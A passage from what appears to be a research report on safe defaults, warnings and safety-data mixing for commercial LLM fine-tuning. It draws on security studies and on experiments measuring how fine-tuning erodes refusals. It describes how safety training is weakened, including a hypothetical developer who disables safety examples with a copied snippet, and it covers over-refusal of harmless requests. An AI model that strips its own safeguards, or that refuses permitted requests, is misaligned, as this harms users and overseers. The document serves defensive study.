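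The researchers concluded that developers didn't know the default was weak. A scan of finished code can't show what developers knew, and some of the code came from libraries that the app's developer may never have read. Still, it seems unlikely that thousands of people compared the options and chose the weakest.

Many developers did override the bad default. The most common encryption call in the dataset explicitly specified CBC. But developers who use CBC must also choose a starting value, and 1,932 apps used a fixed one, which defeats much of CBC's purpose. Overall, 88% of the apps contained at least one of the six mistakes that the program checked for.

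The true figure may be higher, because automatic checkers often detect only the simplest versions of a mistake. Olaiya and Nadkarni (2025) point this out in *From base cases to backdoors*, for which they examined 5,704 calls to encryption functions, sampled from 140,431 calls in 20,508 Android apps.

### Tools that choose for the developer

Egele's group recommended better defaults, but a survey of existing apps can't show whether these would help. In 2017, Acar, Backes and colleagues came closer to testing this with an experiment, reported in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*. They recruited 256 Python developers through the code-sharing site GitHub and gave each a few encryption tasks and one of five programming libraries. Three of the libraries were designed to be easy to use, partly by making decisions for the developer, such as which encryption mode to use. Three-quarters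 of the participants had no background in security.

The table compares each library with PyCrypto, the most popular, on tasks that used a single secret key. The odds of secure code are the number of secure solutions divided by the number of insecure ones, counting only code that worked.

| Library | Designed to be easy | Odds of working code | Odds that working code was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
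| PyCrypto | No | 1 | 1 |
| M2Crypto | No | 0.26 | 2.2 (could be chance) |
| cryptography.io | Yes | 1.7 (could be chance) | 19.3 |
| PyNaCl | Yes | 1.6 (could be chance) | 11.3 |
| Keyczar | Yes | 0.10 | 24.5 |

These differences are large, although the estimates are imprecise, and they are much larger than any benefit from expertise. Python experience made no noticeable difference to security, and a security background multiplied the odds by only about 1.6, which could be due to chance.

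Keyczar had the best security results but ranked worst on almost every other measure. Participants hated its documentation and produced only 23 working solutions with it, 18 of them secure. Outside an experiment, most of these participants would presumably have given up and tried another library, perhaps a less secure one.

The advantage of cryptography.io also depended on the task. The library has a simple layer, in which the difficult decisions are already made, and a low-level layer called "hazmat", in which the developer has to make them. On tasks with public and private key pairs, the odds of secure code were only about one and a half times PyCrypto's. The researchers suspect the advantage was small because the simple layer didn't cover those tasks. A fine-tuning service could have the same problem if its safe preset works for chatbots but a customer wants to train a model to sort invoices.

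In about a fifth of the working solutions (78 of 396), the developer wrongly believed the code was secure. No library clearly reduced this error. The developers had good reason to be careful, because the instructions described an app for investigators whose devices might be confiscated and hacked.

### Safeguards that wait to be asked for

Researchers at the University of Bonn tested whether developers store passwords securely when nobody asks them to. They gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to build the registration page for a university social network. They told only half of the students to store passwords securely, which means scrambling them so that someone who steals the database can't read them. They also split each half between Spring, a web framework with a ready-made tool for storing passwords, and JavaServer Faces, which has none.

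None of the ten students without the instruction stored passwords securely, including the five who used Spring, although all five could explain in interviews how password scrambling works. Among the students with the instruction, three of the five Spring users and one of the five others succeeded. One of the successful Spring users couldn't explain the scrambling correctly and had let the framework do it.

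Some students hadn't thought of password storage as a security matter. Others assumed that in a real company someone else, such as a supervisor or security expert, would deal with it. One student who ignored the instruction explained, "I'm lazy." During a pilot, several participants went back and fixed their code after the closing questionnaire mentioned secure storage, so they evidently had the skills.

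Groups of five are too small for precise comparisons, but Naiakshina (2018) extended the study to 40 students with much the same result. Of the 20 students told to store passwords securely, 14 at least tried to, compared with two of the 20 who were not told to. Because the participants were students, the results may not apply to professional developers.

Spring's tool worked very well, but only for people who went looking for it. The optional safety examples in Amazon's Nova Forge have the same weakness. An earlier comparison of web frameworks, which Acar and colleagues describe, similarly found that automatic protections improved security, while developers forgot or neglected the ones they had to apply by hand.

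### Changing the default for millions of accounts

Companies have tested defaults on a far larger scale than any laboratory could, though they rarely publish the details. The best-documented case is Microsoft's system for managing staff logins, now called Entra ID. When Microsoft first offered multifactor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, fewer than 2% of monthly users had it, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025).

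In October 2019, Microsoft began turning on a package called security defaults for new customers. It requires everyone to register for multifactor login and blocks older login methods. Microsoft said when it introduced the package that it had concluded customers setting up their email "won't configure security settings until they've been hacked". It recommends the package to organizations that don't know where to start.

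Most customers left the package on, and by May 2022 it protected more than 30 million organizations, according to *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022). Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, reported that these organizations had 80% less compromise than Microsoft's customers as a whole.

Multifactor login surely prevents break-ins, but we can't tell from this comparison how many the default prevented. The protected organizations were mostly new customers, while the comparison group included every older one. Older organizations may have more staff, more neglected accounts and more worth stealing. The overall figure also included the protected organizations, which if anything makes the gap look smaller than it was.

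Figures on how many customers keep the defaults are more useful here. Microsoft says on a marketing page that it enabled security defaults for 20 million customers with free accounts and that 94% kept them. This is probably close to the best case. Free customers have less reason to switch because they can't use the more flexible controls that Microsoft sells, and customers who abandoned their accounts also count as keeping the defaults. The 94% can't be compared with the earlier 2% as a before-and-after result, because the 94% is a share of organizations and the 2% is a share of users.

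When Microsoft extended the package to older customers in 2022, it started with those whose work the new default was least likely to interrupt. These customers had never changed their security settings and weren't using the old login methods that the package blocks. Their administrators could postpone the change for 14 days or refuse it. Microsoft evidently still believes in the approach. *Securing our future* (2026), its progress report from July, lists "secure by default" among its principles.

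Google did something similar with personal accounts in 2021, when it began enrolling people automatically in two-step verification, its version of multifactor login. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported that Google had enrolled over 150 million people and had seen a 50% decrease in compromised accounts "among those users". That wording suggests a comparison of the same people before and after enrollment, but 9to5Google, a technology news site, quotes Google as saying that the decrease was "compared to those not enrolled". Kim doesn't say how Google chose whom to enroll or how many people later turned the feature off.

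MongoDB, a popular database, is a well-known example of a default doing harm. For years, a new installation did not require a password unless its owner set one up. In early 2017, attackers wiped tens of thousands of databases that were open to the internet and left ransom notes. Later that year, the company changed the default so that a new installation accepted connections only from its own machine. This is a neat solution because a beginner can still start without a password but has to change the default before strangers can connect. The effect of the change is hard to measure, however, because the attacks also gave owners a strong reason to lock their databases.

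### When the default gets in the way

Multifactor login takes a user a few seconds, but some safe defaults stop a product from working at all. The best evidence about these defaults also comes from Android.

Apps can exchange data with servers over HTTPS, which encrypts it, or over plain HTTP, which may let anyone on the same wireless network read it. In 2018, Google changed the default so that apps built for Android 9 or later couldn't use plain HTTP unless the developer added an exception. By November 2019, its app store required all new apps and updates to be built for at least that version.

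*Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 1.3 million free apps. Developers had written a custom network settings file for 99,212 of them, and 88.87% of those apps had settings that were less secure than the default. This percentage does not apply to developers in general, because those who were happy with the default had no need to write a file, and those who wrote one usually did so to get around a restriction.

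The study's other numbers allow a fairer estimate. It included 565,910 apps built for Android 9 or later. Of these, 84,060 used the settings file to allow plain HTTP again for some or all connections, and 174,369 did so through an older switch. If few apps appear in both counts, about 46% had weakened the default and the rest had kept it.

A second study supports this. For *Towards HTTPS Everywhere on Android*, Possemato and Fratantonio (2020) downloaded 108,542 apps between April and June 2020. Of these, 65,722 were built for Android 9 or later and 35,789 blocked plain HTTP by default. If nearly all of the second group belong to the first, the share is again about 54%. According to Trend Micro's *Mobile Security*, Google announced that 80% of Android apps encrypted their traffic by default by October 2019, up from 0% at the start of 2018. Google may have reached this much higher figure by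 counting differently, for example by ignoring exceptions for single websites. The two academic studies are more transparent, so their estimate is the better one to use.

Keeping half of all developers on the safer setting is a strong result for a default, though well below 94%.

Advertising explains much of the difference. Many free apps earn money by including a library that fetches advertisements from other companies' servers. Some of those servers didn't support HTTPS, so a developer who kept the default could lose income. Possemato and Fratantonio found that the instructions for several popular advertising libraries told developers to allow plain HTTP throughout the app.

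Developers also copied settings without understanding them. Oltrogge and colleagues found 1,609 apps containing an unchanged snippet from the instructions for MoPub, an advertising library. The snippet allowed plain HTTP everywhere except on example.com, a placeholder address that no real app needs to protect. Other developers had copied answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Sample code in a tutorial is effectively the default for anyone who copies it, whatever the product's official default.

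Exceptions were often too broad. A developer can use the settings file to allow plain HTTP for individual websites, and 34,246 of the apps built for Android 9 or later did so. But 57,123 allowed it for every connection, as did all 174,369 that used the older switch. Some exceptions were unnecessary because the servers already supported HTTPS. Oltrogge and colleagues tested 20 apps that allowed plain HTTP and were likely to handle sensitive information. Eleven of them used plain HTTP, and all eleven exposed login details such as usernames or passwords.

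These were not just amateurs' mistakes. Gmail and WhatsApp, with billions of downloads each, were among the apps that permitted plain HTTP.

A similar thing could easily happen in fine-tuning. Suppose a service mixes safety examples into the furniture shop's training file, and the finished chatbot refuses to tell a customer how to kill woodworm in an oak table. The web developer searches for the problem and finds a forum post with a line of code that sets the share of safety examples to zero. After she uses it, the chatbot answers the woodworm question, and she has no reason to check what else it will answer. López-Ávila and colleagues showed that this kind of over-refusal is a side effect of safety training, so a platform should expect customers to run into it.

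Android's experience suggests that allowing narrow or temporary exceptions is better than making the default harder to change. Possemato and Fratantonio designed an extension that would let a developer loosen the rules for an advertising library and keep them for the rest of the app. A fine-tuning service could similarly let the shop add a few harmless questions about pests that the model should answer, without removing the other safety examples. Android also has settings for testing that loosen the rules while a developer looks for bugs and have no effect in the published app. Because these exceptions end automatically, they are much safer than ones a developer has to remember to remove. Over 10,000 apps in Oltrogge's study used the testing settings.

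A platform could instead make the protection compulsory, but it would then have to enforce the rule properly. Google announced in 2016 and 2017 that its app store would block apps that failed to check a server's identity correctly. When Oltrogge and colleagues submitted vulnerable apps of their own, the store caught only the most obvious cases. They also found vulnerable code of this kind in 5,511 of the 15,000 published apps they scanned.

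All of these studies of developers' code predate the widespread use of AI coding assistants, or at least don't examine it. Assistants could leave secure defaults alone, or they could reproduce the workarounds that developers used to copy from forums. This matters for fine-tuning because the shop's developer may well ask an assistant to write her training script, in which case the assistant picks the settings and she may never see them.

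### A kept default can still fail

A default has less control over the outcome in fine-tuning than in encryption. If Android's default had been CBC with a random starting value, every app that kept it would have had that protection, whatever data the app encrypted. In fine-tuning, the model's behavior also depends on the developer's own examples, which she uploads to change that behavior.

It helps to separate two questions that are almost the same in the case of encryption. Let *k* be the share of developers who keep a default. Let *p*<sub>kept</sub> be the share of their models that stay safe, and *p*<sub>changed</sub> the same share among everyone else. Then the overall share of safe models is

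$$P(\text{safe}) = k\,p_{\text{kept}} + (1-k)\,p_{\text{changed}}$$

For an encryption mode, *p*<sub>kept</sub> is close to 1, so the outcome depends almost entirely on *k*. This is why security researchers count how many developers keep a setting. For fine-tuning, nobody knows *p*<sub>kept</sub>, and it will differ between models and datasets.

When most customers already keep a fine-tuning default, improving it can make more models safe than making it compulsory. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 94% of customers keep the default, and that models stay safe 70% of the time with it and 40% of the time without it. Overall, about 68% of models would be safe. Making the default compulsory would raise this to only 70%. Improving the training method so that 95% of models trained with the default stay safe would raise it to about 92%, even if the remaining customers still changed their settings.

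Experiments suggest that *p*<sub>kept</sub> depends on the customer's file. Yi and colleagues mixed safety examples into training data, and these worked much less well when more of the customer's own examples were harmful, even though the protection was switched on every time. Those files were more harmful than anything the furniture shop would upload, but a platform can't know in advance which sort of file it will receive, whatever settings it chooses.

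Security settings have a milder version of this problem. Egele and colleagues found Google's advertising library AdMob in 36% of the apps they examined. Its developers correctly kept the default random starting value for encryption, but they also wrote a fixed key into the code, so anyone who extracted the key could decrypt the data.

A computer program could find AdMob's mistake by reading the code, and Egele and colleagues checked thousands of apps this way without running them. But nobody can determine a model's harmful-answer rate from its training settings or, at present, from its weights. Somebody has to test the model, and the result is still an estimate.

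Much of the security evidence still applies because it is about how developers behave. Developers who don't know about a danger won't look for protection against it, whether the danger is a stolen password file or a chatbot that has stopped refusing harmful requests. A fine-tuning service should therefore turn its safeguards on by default and include them in the sample code that customers copy. It should also expect customers to remove any safeguard that spoils their product, and let them fix the specific problem without losing the rest of the protection.

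Guo and colleagues showed with Llama and Qwen that the same training can leave one model much less safe than another, so a default that works for one model may fail for its successor. For model customization, then, a vendor can't choose a good setting once and then just count how many people keep it. It would have to test its defaults again whenever it offers a new model, on the kinds of files its customers upload.

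## Do warnings change what developers do?

Warnings work better than their reputation suggests, but their effect depends heavily on how and when they appear. In one experiment, most programmers fixed insecure code when a warning interrupted them and showed them how. Companies that sell fine-tuning put much of their safety advice in documentation, where a busy developer may never see it.

### Advice in the documentation

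OpenAI's advice that customers run their own evaluations comes at the end of the safety section, near the bottom of a long guide, after the instructions for formatting data, uploading it and starting the job. A highlighted note further up begins "Good evals first!", but it is about whether the new model does its job better than the old one. OpenAI doesn't mention anywhere in the guide that harmless training data can weaken refusals.

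Customers can run a job without finishing the guide, so what they see in the job itself matters more. A customer whose model passes OpenAI's safety test may learn very little. The job log that Fraser and colleagues published in 2025 has only one line about safety, a notice that the "usage policy evaluations" are complete and the model is ready to use. The notice includes no scores or comparison with the original model.

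Amazon is more direct. AWS requires customers to test their own applications and warns that changing a model "can impact safety, fairness, and other properties". But the warning comes late in the guide, long after the sample configuration files that customers are likely to copy. By then, customers who care only about their own task will have read AWS's advice to train without Amazon's data, and so without the safety examples it contains.

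### Do people who fine-tune models test them for safety?

No published survey seems to have asked customers of fine-tuning services whether they run safety tests. The closest evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where people share open-weight models, usually with a documentation page called a model card. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, collected the cards of models derived from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. They used a keyword filter to narrow these to 521 and a language model to judge what each card documented. Only 60 cards, about 12%, described any safety aim or measure.

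The other developers may have tested their models without writing about it. But a card could count among the 60 just by stating an intention, so the share that reported an actual safety test is probably lower than 12%. People who publish models on Hugging Face may also behave differently from businesses that buy a hosted service.

The model cards of well-known models are often poor examples for beginners to copy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, which include many original models from large companies. About three-quarters had cards with a section or field on safety, but it often contained only a general disclaimer, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone had tested it. More popular models were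 no better documented.

Some of these developers would have learned something they needed to know by testing their models. Han and Takahashi ran safety tests on seven fine-tuned versions of Llama. Six scored between 1 and 14 percentage points worse than Meta's original, and the seventh scored 6 points better. The average doesn't mean much, because the researchers chose the models for variety and someone had deliberately weakened one model's refusals. The spread is more useful because it shows that a developer can infer little about her own model from the fact that fine-tuning can reduce safety.

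### What people do with browser warnings

Researchers have studied warnings to the public, mostly in web browsers, far more than warnings to developers. In early laboratory studies, participants often ignored more than half of the warnings they saw. But some later said they had felt safe in the laboratory or had wanted to finish the task.

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analyzed 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed on people's own computers in May and June 2013. They measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the website.

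| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't confirm that the connection is secure | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded every warning except Chrome's connection warning, one of the six. The gap between Chrome and Firefox may have several causes. Firefox offered to remember a user's decision about a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Chrome also blocked insecure connections to some important sites outright, which removed cases where users might have been more careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

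False alarms probably matter too. Warnings about harmful software and fake sites were almost always correct, but a connection warning often meant only that a website's owner had misconfigured the site. Chrome users dismissed the most common kind of connection warning 82% of the time, compared with 57% for warnings about expired security certificates. They also dismissed the most common kind more quickly than rarer kinds. The researchers interpret this pattern as warning fatigue, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

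Technical skill doesn't seem to make people more careful. Linux users, who tend to know more about computers, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's warnings about fake sites, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, even though Linux gives no special protection against such sites. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be more confident or more curious, or may find warnings patronizing. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, but it is a reason not to assume that developers will pay more attention to warnings than the public does.

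Users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of connection warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened the technical details. If a fine-tuning service shows a short notice with a link to its safety guide, developers will probably open the guide about as rarely.

Google later redesigned Chrome's connection warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, rewrote the text in plain language and gave examples of what an attacker might steal, such as passwords or credit card numbers. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and moved the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". Then they tested the changes on users of pre-release versions of Chrome:

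| Text | Layout | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 69.1% |
| New | Old | 67.9% |
| New | New | 41.7% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the layout. After Google released the new warning to everyone, the click-through rate fell from 63% to 38%, and it was still 39% several months later.

People didn't understand the new warning much better than the old one. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers. The share who chose correctly was 49.2% with the new text, about what random guessing would produce, and 37.7% with the old text.

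So a good layout can steer people who don't understand the danger, which is encouraging for a service whose customers know nothing about model safety. But the safe choice in a browser is to leave the page, and the user usually loses little by doing so. A developer who abandons her fine-tuned model loses what she paid for, so she needs a way to make it safe.

### Warnings for programmers

For *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018), Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues built such a warning into PyCrypto, the popular encryption library that Acar and colleagues had studied. When a developer ran code that used a weak encryption method, a red message appeared in the console, the window that displays a program's output. The message included the name of the method, the file and line number, an explanation that someone might be able to read the data, secure replacement code, and an instruction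 for switching the warning off.

The experiment had 53 participants, who averaged almost 16 years of experience in software development. Each had to encrypt some text and to create an encryption key and store it safely. Some used the ordinary library, and others used the modified one without knowing it had been modified. The modified library showed its warning for 11 solutions, and developers then made 8 of them secure. With the ordinary library, 22 solutions contained mistakes that would have triggered the warning, and developers fixed only one of them.

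That is a large difference, even for such a small sample. Five more people quit the study after seeing a warning. If we count all five as failures, the success rate falls from 73% to 50%, which is still far above 1 in 22. A bigger concern is that the participants were presumably more motivated than most developers, since the researchers emailed more than 38,000 people, offered no payment and ended up with 53 usable participants. The instructions, borrowed from Acar's study, also gave participants a reason to think about security.

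Half of the insecure solutions written with the modified library contained mistakes that the library didn't check for, so the developers got no warning about them. Some developers who did get a warning struggled to make the suggested code run but found another secure method, and one turned the warning off.

In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tried to reach programmers earlier, while they were still looking for code to copy. They built a version of Stack Overflow that displayed warnings on insecure examples, recommended secure ones, and showed a reminder if someone copied an insecure example anyway. They gave 27 people, mostly students, an hour to complete five encryption tasks. Sixteen used the modified site and 11 used the ordinary one.

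The modified site helped a lot with some tasks. When participants had to create an encryption key, 85% of the solutions from the modified site were secure, compared with 40% from the ordinary one. For checking a server's identity, the figures were 77% and 33%. On two other tasks, most solutions were insecure even with the modified site.

The warnings beside the code did not change the ratio of insecure to secure examples that people copied. But people who used the modified site tended to discard the insecure code before pasting it into their own program. Fischer and colleagues think the reminder caused this, which is plausible, but they didn't test the reminder separately. Their explanation fits the University of Bonn's pilot study of password storage, where a closing questionnaire had a similar effect.

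### What made the difference

These studies suggest that timing matters most. The warnings that worked appeared just before or just after someone took a risky step, while they could still change course. A ready solution also seems to help if it is easy to reach. Gorski and colleagues put replacement code inside the warning, whereas Fischer and colleagues also listed links to safer posts, which participants clicked only 22 times.

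There is less evidence that explaining the consequences helps. Gorski and colleagues explained them but tested only one design, so nobody knows how much the explanation contributed. In Chrome, new text about stolen passwords made almost no difference until the layout changed as well. Explaining the consequences is still worthwhile for a developer who has never heard of the problem, because otherwise she has no reason to accept the solution.

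False alarms are the easiest way to make a warning ineffective. Gorski's team largely avoided them because a weak encryption method is weak in any program. They are harder to avoid in fine-tuning, because the same kind of training can damage one model and leave another unharmed.

The researchers who designed these early warnings for programmers relied mainly on studies of the public and security experts' opinions. *Listen to Developers* (2020) criticizes this and describes the console as a central source of information for developers. For someone who fine-tunes a model, the closest equivalent to the console is the job's log or status page.

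### A better warning for fine-tuning

Suppose the furniture shop's web developer sees a notice above the upload button that fine-tuning may weaken her model's refusals. She hasn't trained anything yet, so she doesn't know whether this will happen to her, and the notice includes nothing she can do about it. If she trains a new version every month, she will see the same notice each time. For some models, such as the GPT-4o-mini models that Fraser and colleagues trained, it will also be a false alarm.

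A platform could instead test the model before and after training and warn her only if it has become noticeably less safe. Qi and colleagues' figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo imply that it fully complied with about 18 of their 330 harmful requests before training on harmless data and about 105 afterwards. The shop's developer could see two numbers like these when her job finishes, along with a sentence about what customers might get the chatbot to write. Below them, a prominent button would retrain the model with safety examples added to her file, and a plainer link would let her use the model as it is.

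No study has compared these two kinds of message for fine-tuning, so the case for the second is inferred from research on browsers and encryption. The inference is fairly strong because the second message has the features that worked there and would produce far fewer false alarms. The general notice still has some value because it takes almost no effort to add, and developers can learn about the risk from it even on platforms that don't test models.

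The practical obstacles look modest. In the log that Fraser and colleagues published, training took 42 minutes and the safety evaluation finished 13 minutes later, before anyone could use the model. A platform that already runs such a test would need to run it only once on each original model to have a comparison. Retraining isn't very expensive either. Fraser's team paid $17.42 to train a model on Alpaca and $37.95 to train one on Dolly, and the shop's file is far smaller than either dataset.

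The platform would have to put the warning where developers will see it. Some start their jobs from a program and never open the website. OpenAI lets them retrieve the details of a failed safety test, but only by requesting a particular type of event from the job's record. The warning would be better placed in the ordinary status reply that every such program already checks.

A warning might eventually point to the training examples that caused the damage, much as Gorski's pointed to a line of code. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) proposes scoring each example by how much it contributes to the loss of safety, including harmless-looking examples that content filters miss. If the method proves reliable, the shop's developer could remove or rewrite a few exchanges instead of guessing what was wrong with all four hundred.

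Retraining a model with safety examples can make it refuse harmless requests, a side effect that replacing a weak cipher does not have. The platform should therefore also show the developer how often the new model refuses such requests. Otherwise she may learn about the refusals from her customers, go back to the unsafe version and ignore the next warning.

The tool should also be careful about reassuring the developer. In Fischer's experiment, four insecure solutions contained code that the modified site had wrongly recommended as secure. A developer who sees on a status page that her model has passed a safety test has little reason to test it herself, so the page should at least name the kinds of harm the test covered.

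## Does mixing in safety examples preserve alignment?

A button that retrains the furniture shop's model with safety examples will usually work if the examples are good, and good examples add little to the amount of training data. But in two studies from 2026, adding a popular public safety dataset made some models several times more likely to give harmful answers than adding nothing. Safety examples can also make a model refuse harmless requests. And if the customer's file contains bad answers, mixing in good ones may leave the damage in place but stop ordinary test questions from revealing it.

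### Two pulls on the same weights

Suppose safety examples make up a share *r* of the training mix. Training then minimizes a weighted average of two losses:

$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = (1-r)\,L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + r\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

Here *L*<sub>user</sub> is the loss on the customer's examples and *L*<sub>safe</sub> is the loss on the safety examples. If *r* is 10%, the customer's examples count nine times as much as the safety examples in every update.

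A single small update changes the safety loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\left[(1-r)\,g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}} + r\,\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2\right]$$

where η is the learning rate and the *g*'s are the gradients of the two losses. The term with the squared length is never negative, so the safety examples always push their own loss down. The other term depends on the customer's file. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, it is negative, and the customer's examples undo some or all of the benefit.

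Yi and colleagues found almost no conflict between the gradients for a harmless file, but the conflict grew with the share of harmful examples. The cosine similarity was −0.05 when a quarter of the file was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. A file like the shop's therefore conflicts very little with the safety examples at any one step. The model's refusals can still weaken, because the formula describes only one small update and side effects can build up over many. Once side effects build up, the loss on the safety examples rises, and their gradient grows and pulls the model back. Without the safety examples, nothing in the training corrects the drift.

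When the customer's file contains harmful examples, plain mixing can fail to preserve alignment. One likely reason is that the model soon nearly memorizes its small set of safety examples, so their gradient shrinks while the harmful examples keep changing the model. SafeGrad removes the part of the customer's gradient that opposes the safety gradient. On partly harmful files, it averaged 4.0% unsafe answers, compared with 22.8% for plain mixing and 32.8% for Lisa, an older method that alternates between the customer's data and the safety data.

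### A few hundred examples

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They took 20,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of which paired a harmful instruction with a refusal written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then used LoRA to train three open-weight models on each mixture.

Without safety examples, the smaller of the researchers' two LLaMA models gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples. With 500 to 1,000, or roughly 2% to 5% of the mix, it fell substantially, and scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

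The models in this experiment had never had safety training, so the examples had to teach them to refuse. A fine-tuning service has the easier job of preserving existing refusals. The result is still a rough guide to how few examples can make a difference.

It also found that safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") protected the model less well against harmful instructions than examples phrased as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). A platform whose customers build chatbots, summarizers and sorting tools may need safety examples in more than one format.

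Adding more safety examples made the models too cautious. Bianchi and colleagues tested them on 50 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious answers to more than half of them. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too few harmless requests of this kind.

### Why the woodworm question gets refused

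Later work supports that suspicion. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), adding pairs of harmful requests and refusals made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B resist more than 90% of harmful requests, but they also refused more than 20% of requests that only seemed harmful. These mistaken refusals appeared early in training. Training on one request changes the model's response to others that it processes in a similar way. If the model handles "How do I kill woodworm?" much like "How do I kill my neighbor?", learning to refuse the second also makes it more likely to refuse the first.

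Adding more safety examples tends to increase over-refusal while improving safety less and less. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports both trends, measuring over-refusal with XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, and finds that small, carefully selected samples offer a better balance. In an extreme case, López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model on refusals alone, and it refused most of those questions.

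The most direct remedy for over-refusal is to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a way to build these requests from the words and phrases that a model associates with refusal. In one of its experiments, the harmful-answer rate fell from 84.55% to 9.70%, with much less over-refusal than other methods caused. When the harmless requests resembled the harmful ones less closely, the model refused more requests of both kinds.

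It is less clear how many look-alikes a platform needs. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tried 15 combinations and settled on 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 harmless ones. An equal split is a reasonable starting point, though it may not be the best ratio for other models or datasets.

The wording of the refusals matters too. A typical refusal contains a refusal statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on the statement, the reason, or both. Models trained only on reasons wrongly refused fewer harmless requests, with safety sets of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 examples. Models may extend the apology to harmless requests so easily because it fits any request, whereas a reason has to address a particular one.

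For the furniture shop, all this suggests that a platform should supply harmless questions about pests, glue and sharp tools along with its refusals.

### When safety data makes a model less safe

A developer who reads about data mixing might add examples from a public safety dataset to her training file, which could backfire badly. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open-weight models on seven harmless tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation. For every 100 task examples, they added one safety example from one of two public datasets, BeaverTails or Aegis.

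The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers across the seven tasks and three safety tests. "Selected" means the examples were chosen using a method the researchers designed.

| Model | No safety examples | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, selected | Aegis, random | Aegis, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 20.2 | 59.2 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1 | 50.1 | 12.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
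| Mistral-7B | 78.8 | 88.3 | 62.4 | 37.8 | 30.0 |

Random examples from Aegis helped all three models, while random examples from BeaverTails hurt all three. Zhang and colleagues blame noisy, low-quality answers in BeaverTails. Another group, discussed below, also found that BeaverTails made three of four models much more harmful, so the effect is unlikely to be a fluke.

To select better examples, Zhang's group looked for requests that the model currently handles badly. They gave the model each harmful request from the dataset and compared its own answer with the dataset's safe one:

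$$\text{score}_i = R(x_i, y_i^{\text{safe}}) - R(x_i, y_i^{\text{model}})$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the request, and *R* measures how much closer the model's internal activations for a request and answer are to those for known refusals than to those for known harmful answers. A high score means that the safe answer is a refusal and the model's own answer is not. The model learns something new from such an example but little from a request it already refuses.

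Some of the benefit comes simply from filtering for refusals. The researchers considered only examples in which the answer really was a refusal, while the random samples could contain anything in the dataset. They also tested a method from *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* that keeps only refusals and balances them across types of harm. With BeaverTails, this method lowered Llama's rate from 59.2% to 27.9%, which was still worse than adding no safety examples.

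Safer models generally refused more of XSTest's harmless requests in these experiments too. Accuracy on the customer's task usually changed by less than two percentage points, so a developer who tests only task accuracy would miss both the harm from bad safety data and the over-refusal from good data.

### Using the model's own safety examples

The obvious data to mix in are the examples that the model's maker used for safety training. Makers rarely publish them, even for open-weight models. This is a problem for services that host other companies' open-weight models, but not for companies that fine-tune their own models.

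Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, get around this by having the model write substitutes. They prompt it to produce requests on safety-related topics, remove duplicates and irrelevant requests, and have the model answer the rest. A separate safety classifier checks the answers, and the researchers replace unsafe ones with safe ones. The resulting examples make up 10% of the training mix.

In one study, researchers tested four models on five harmless tasks. Mixing in generated safety examples reduced the average share of harmful answers after fine-tuning from 6.28% to 0.58% for Llama3, from 16.41% to 10.70% for Qwen2.5, and from 45.54% to 13.68% for Mistral. Using examples from the BeaverTails dataset instead raised Llama3's rate to 31.60%.

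The fourth model, OLMo2, is a useful check because its makers published their training data. Harmful answers fell from 0.95% to 0.60% with the original safety examples and to 0.50% with generated ones. The generated examples worked about as well as the original ones, though OLMo2 gave so few harmful answers to begin with that there was little room for a difference.

A further experiment by Fang and colleagues indicates that most of Llama's improvement came from learning to refuse requests that it used to answer, rather than from rehearsing refusals it already gave, as their term "replay" suggests. When they used Llama's own answers without correcting them, the rate barely fell, from 6.28% to 5.91%. Removing the unsafe answers brought it to 4.99%, but replacing them with safe ones brought it to 0.58%.

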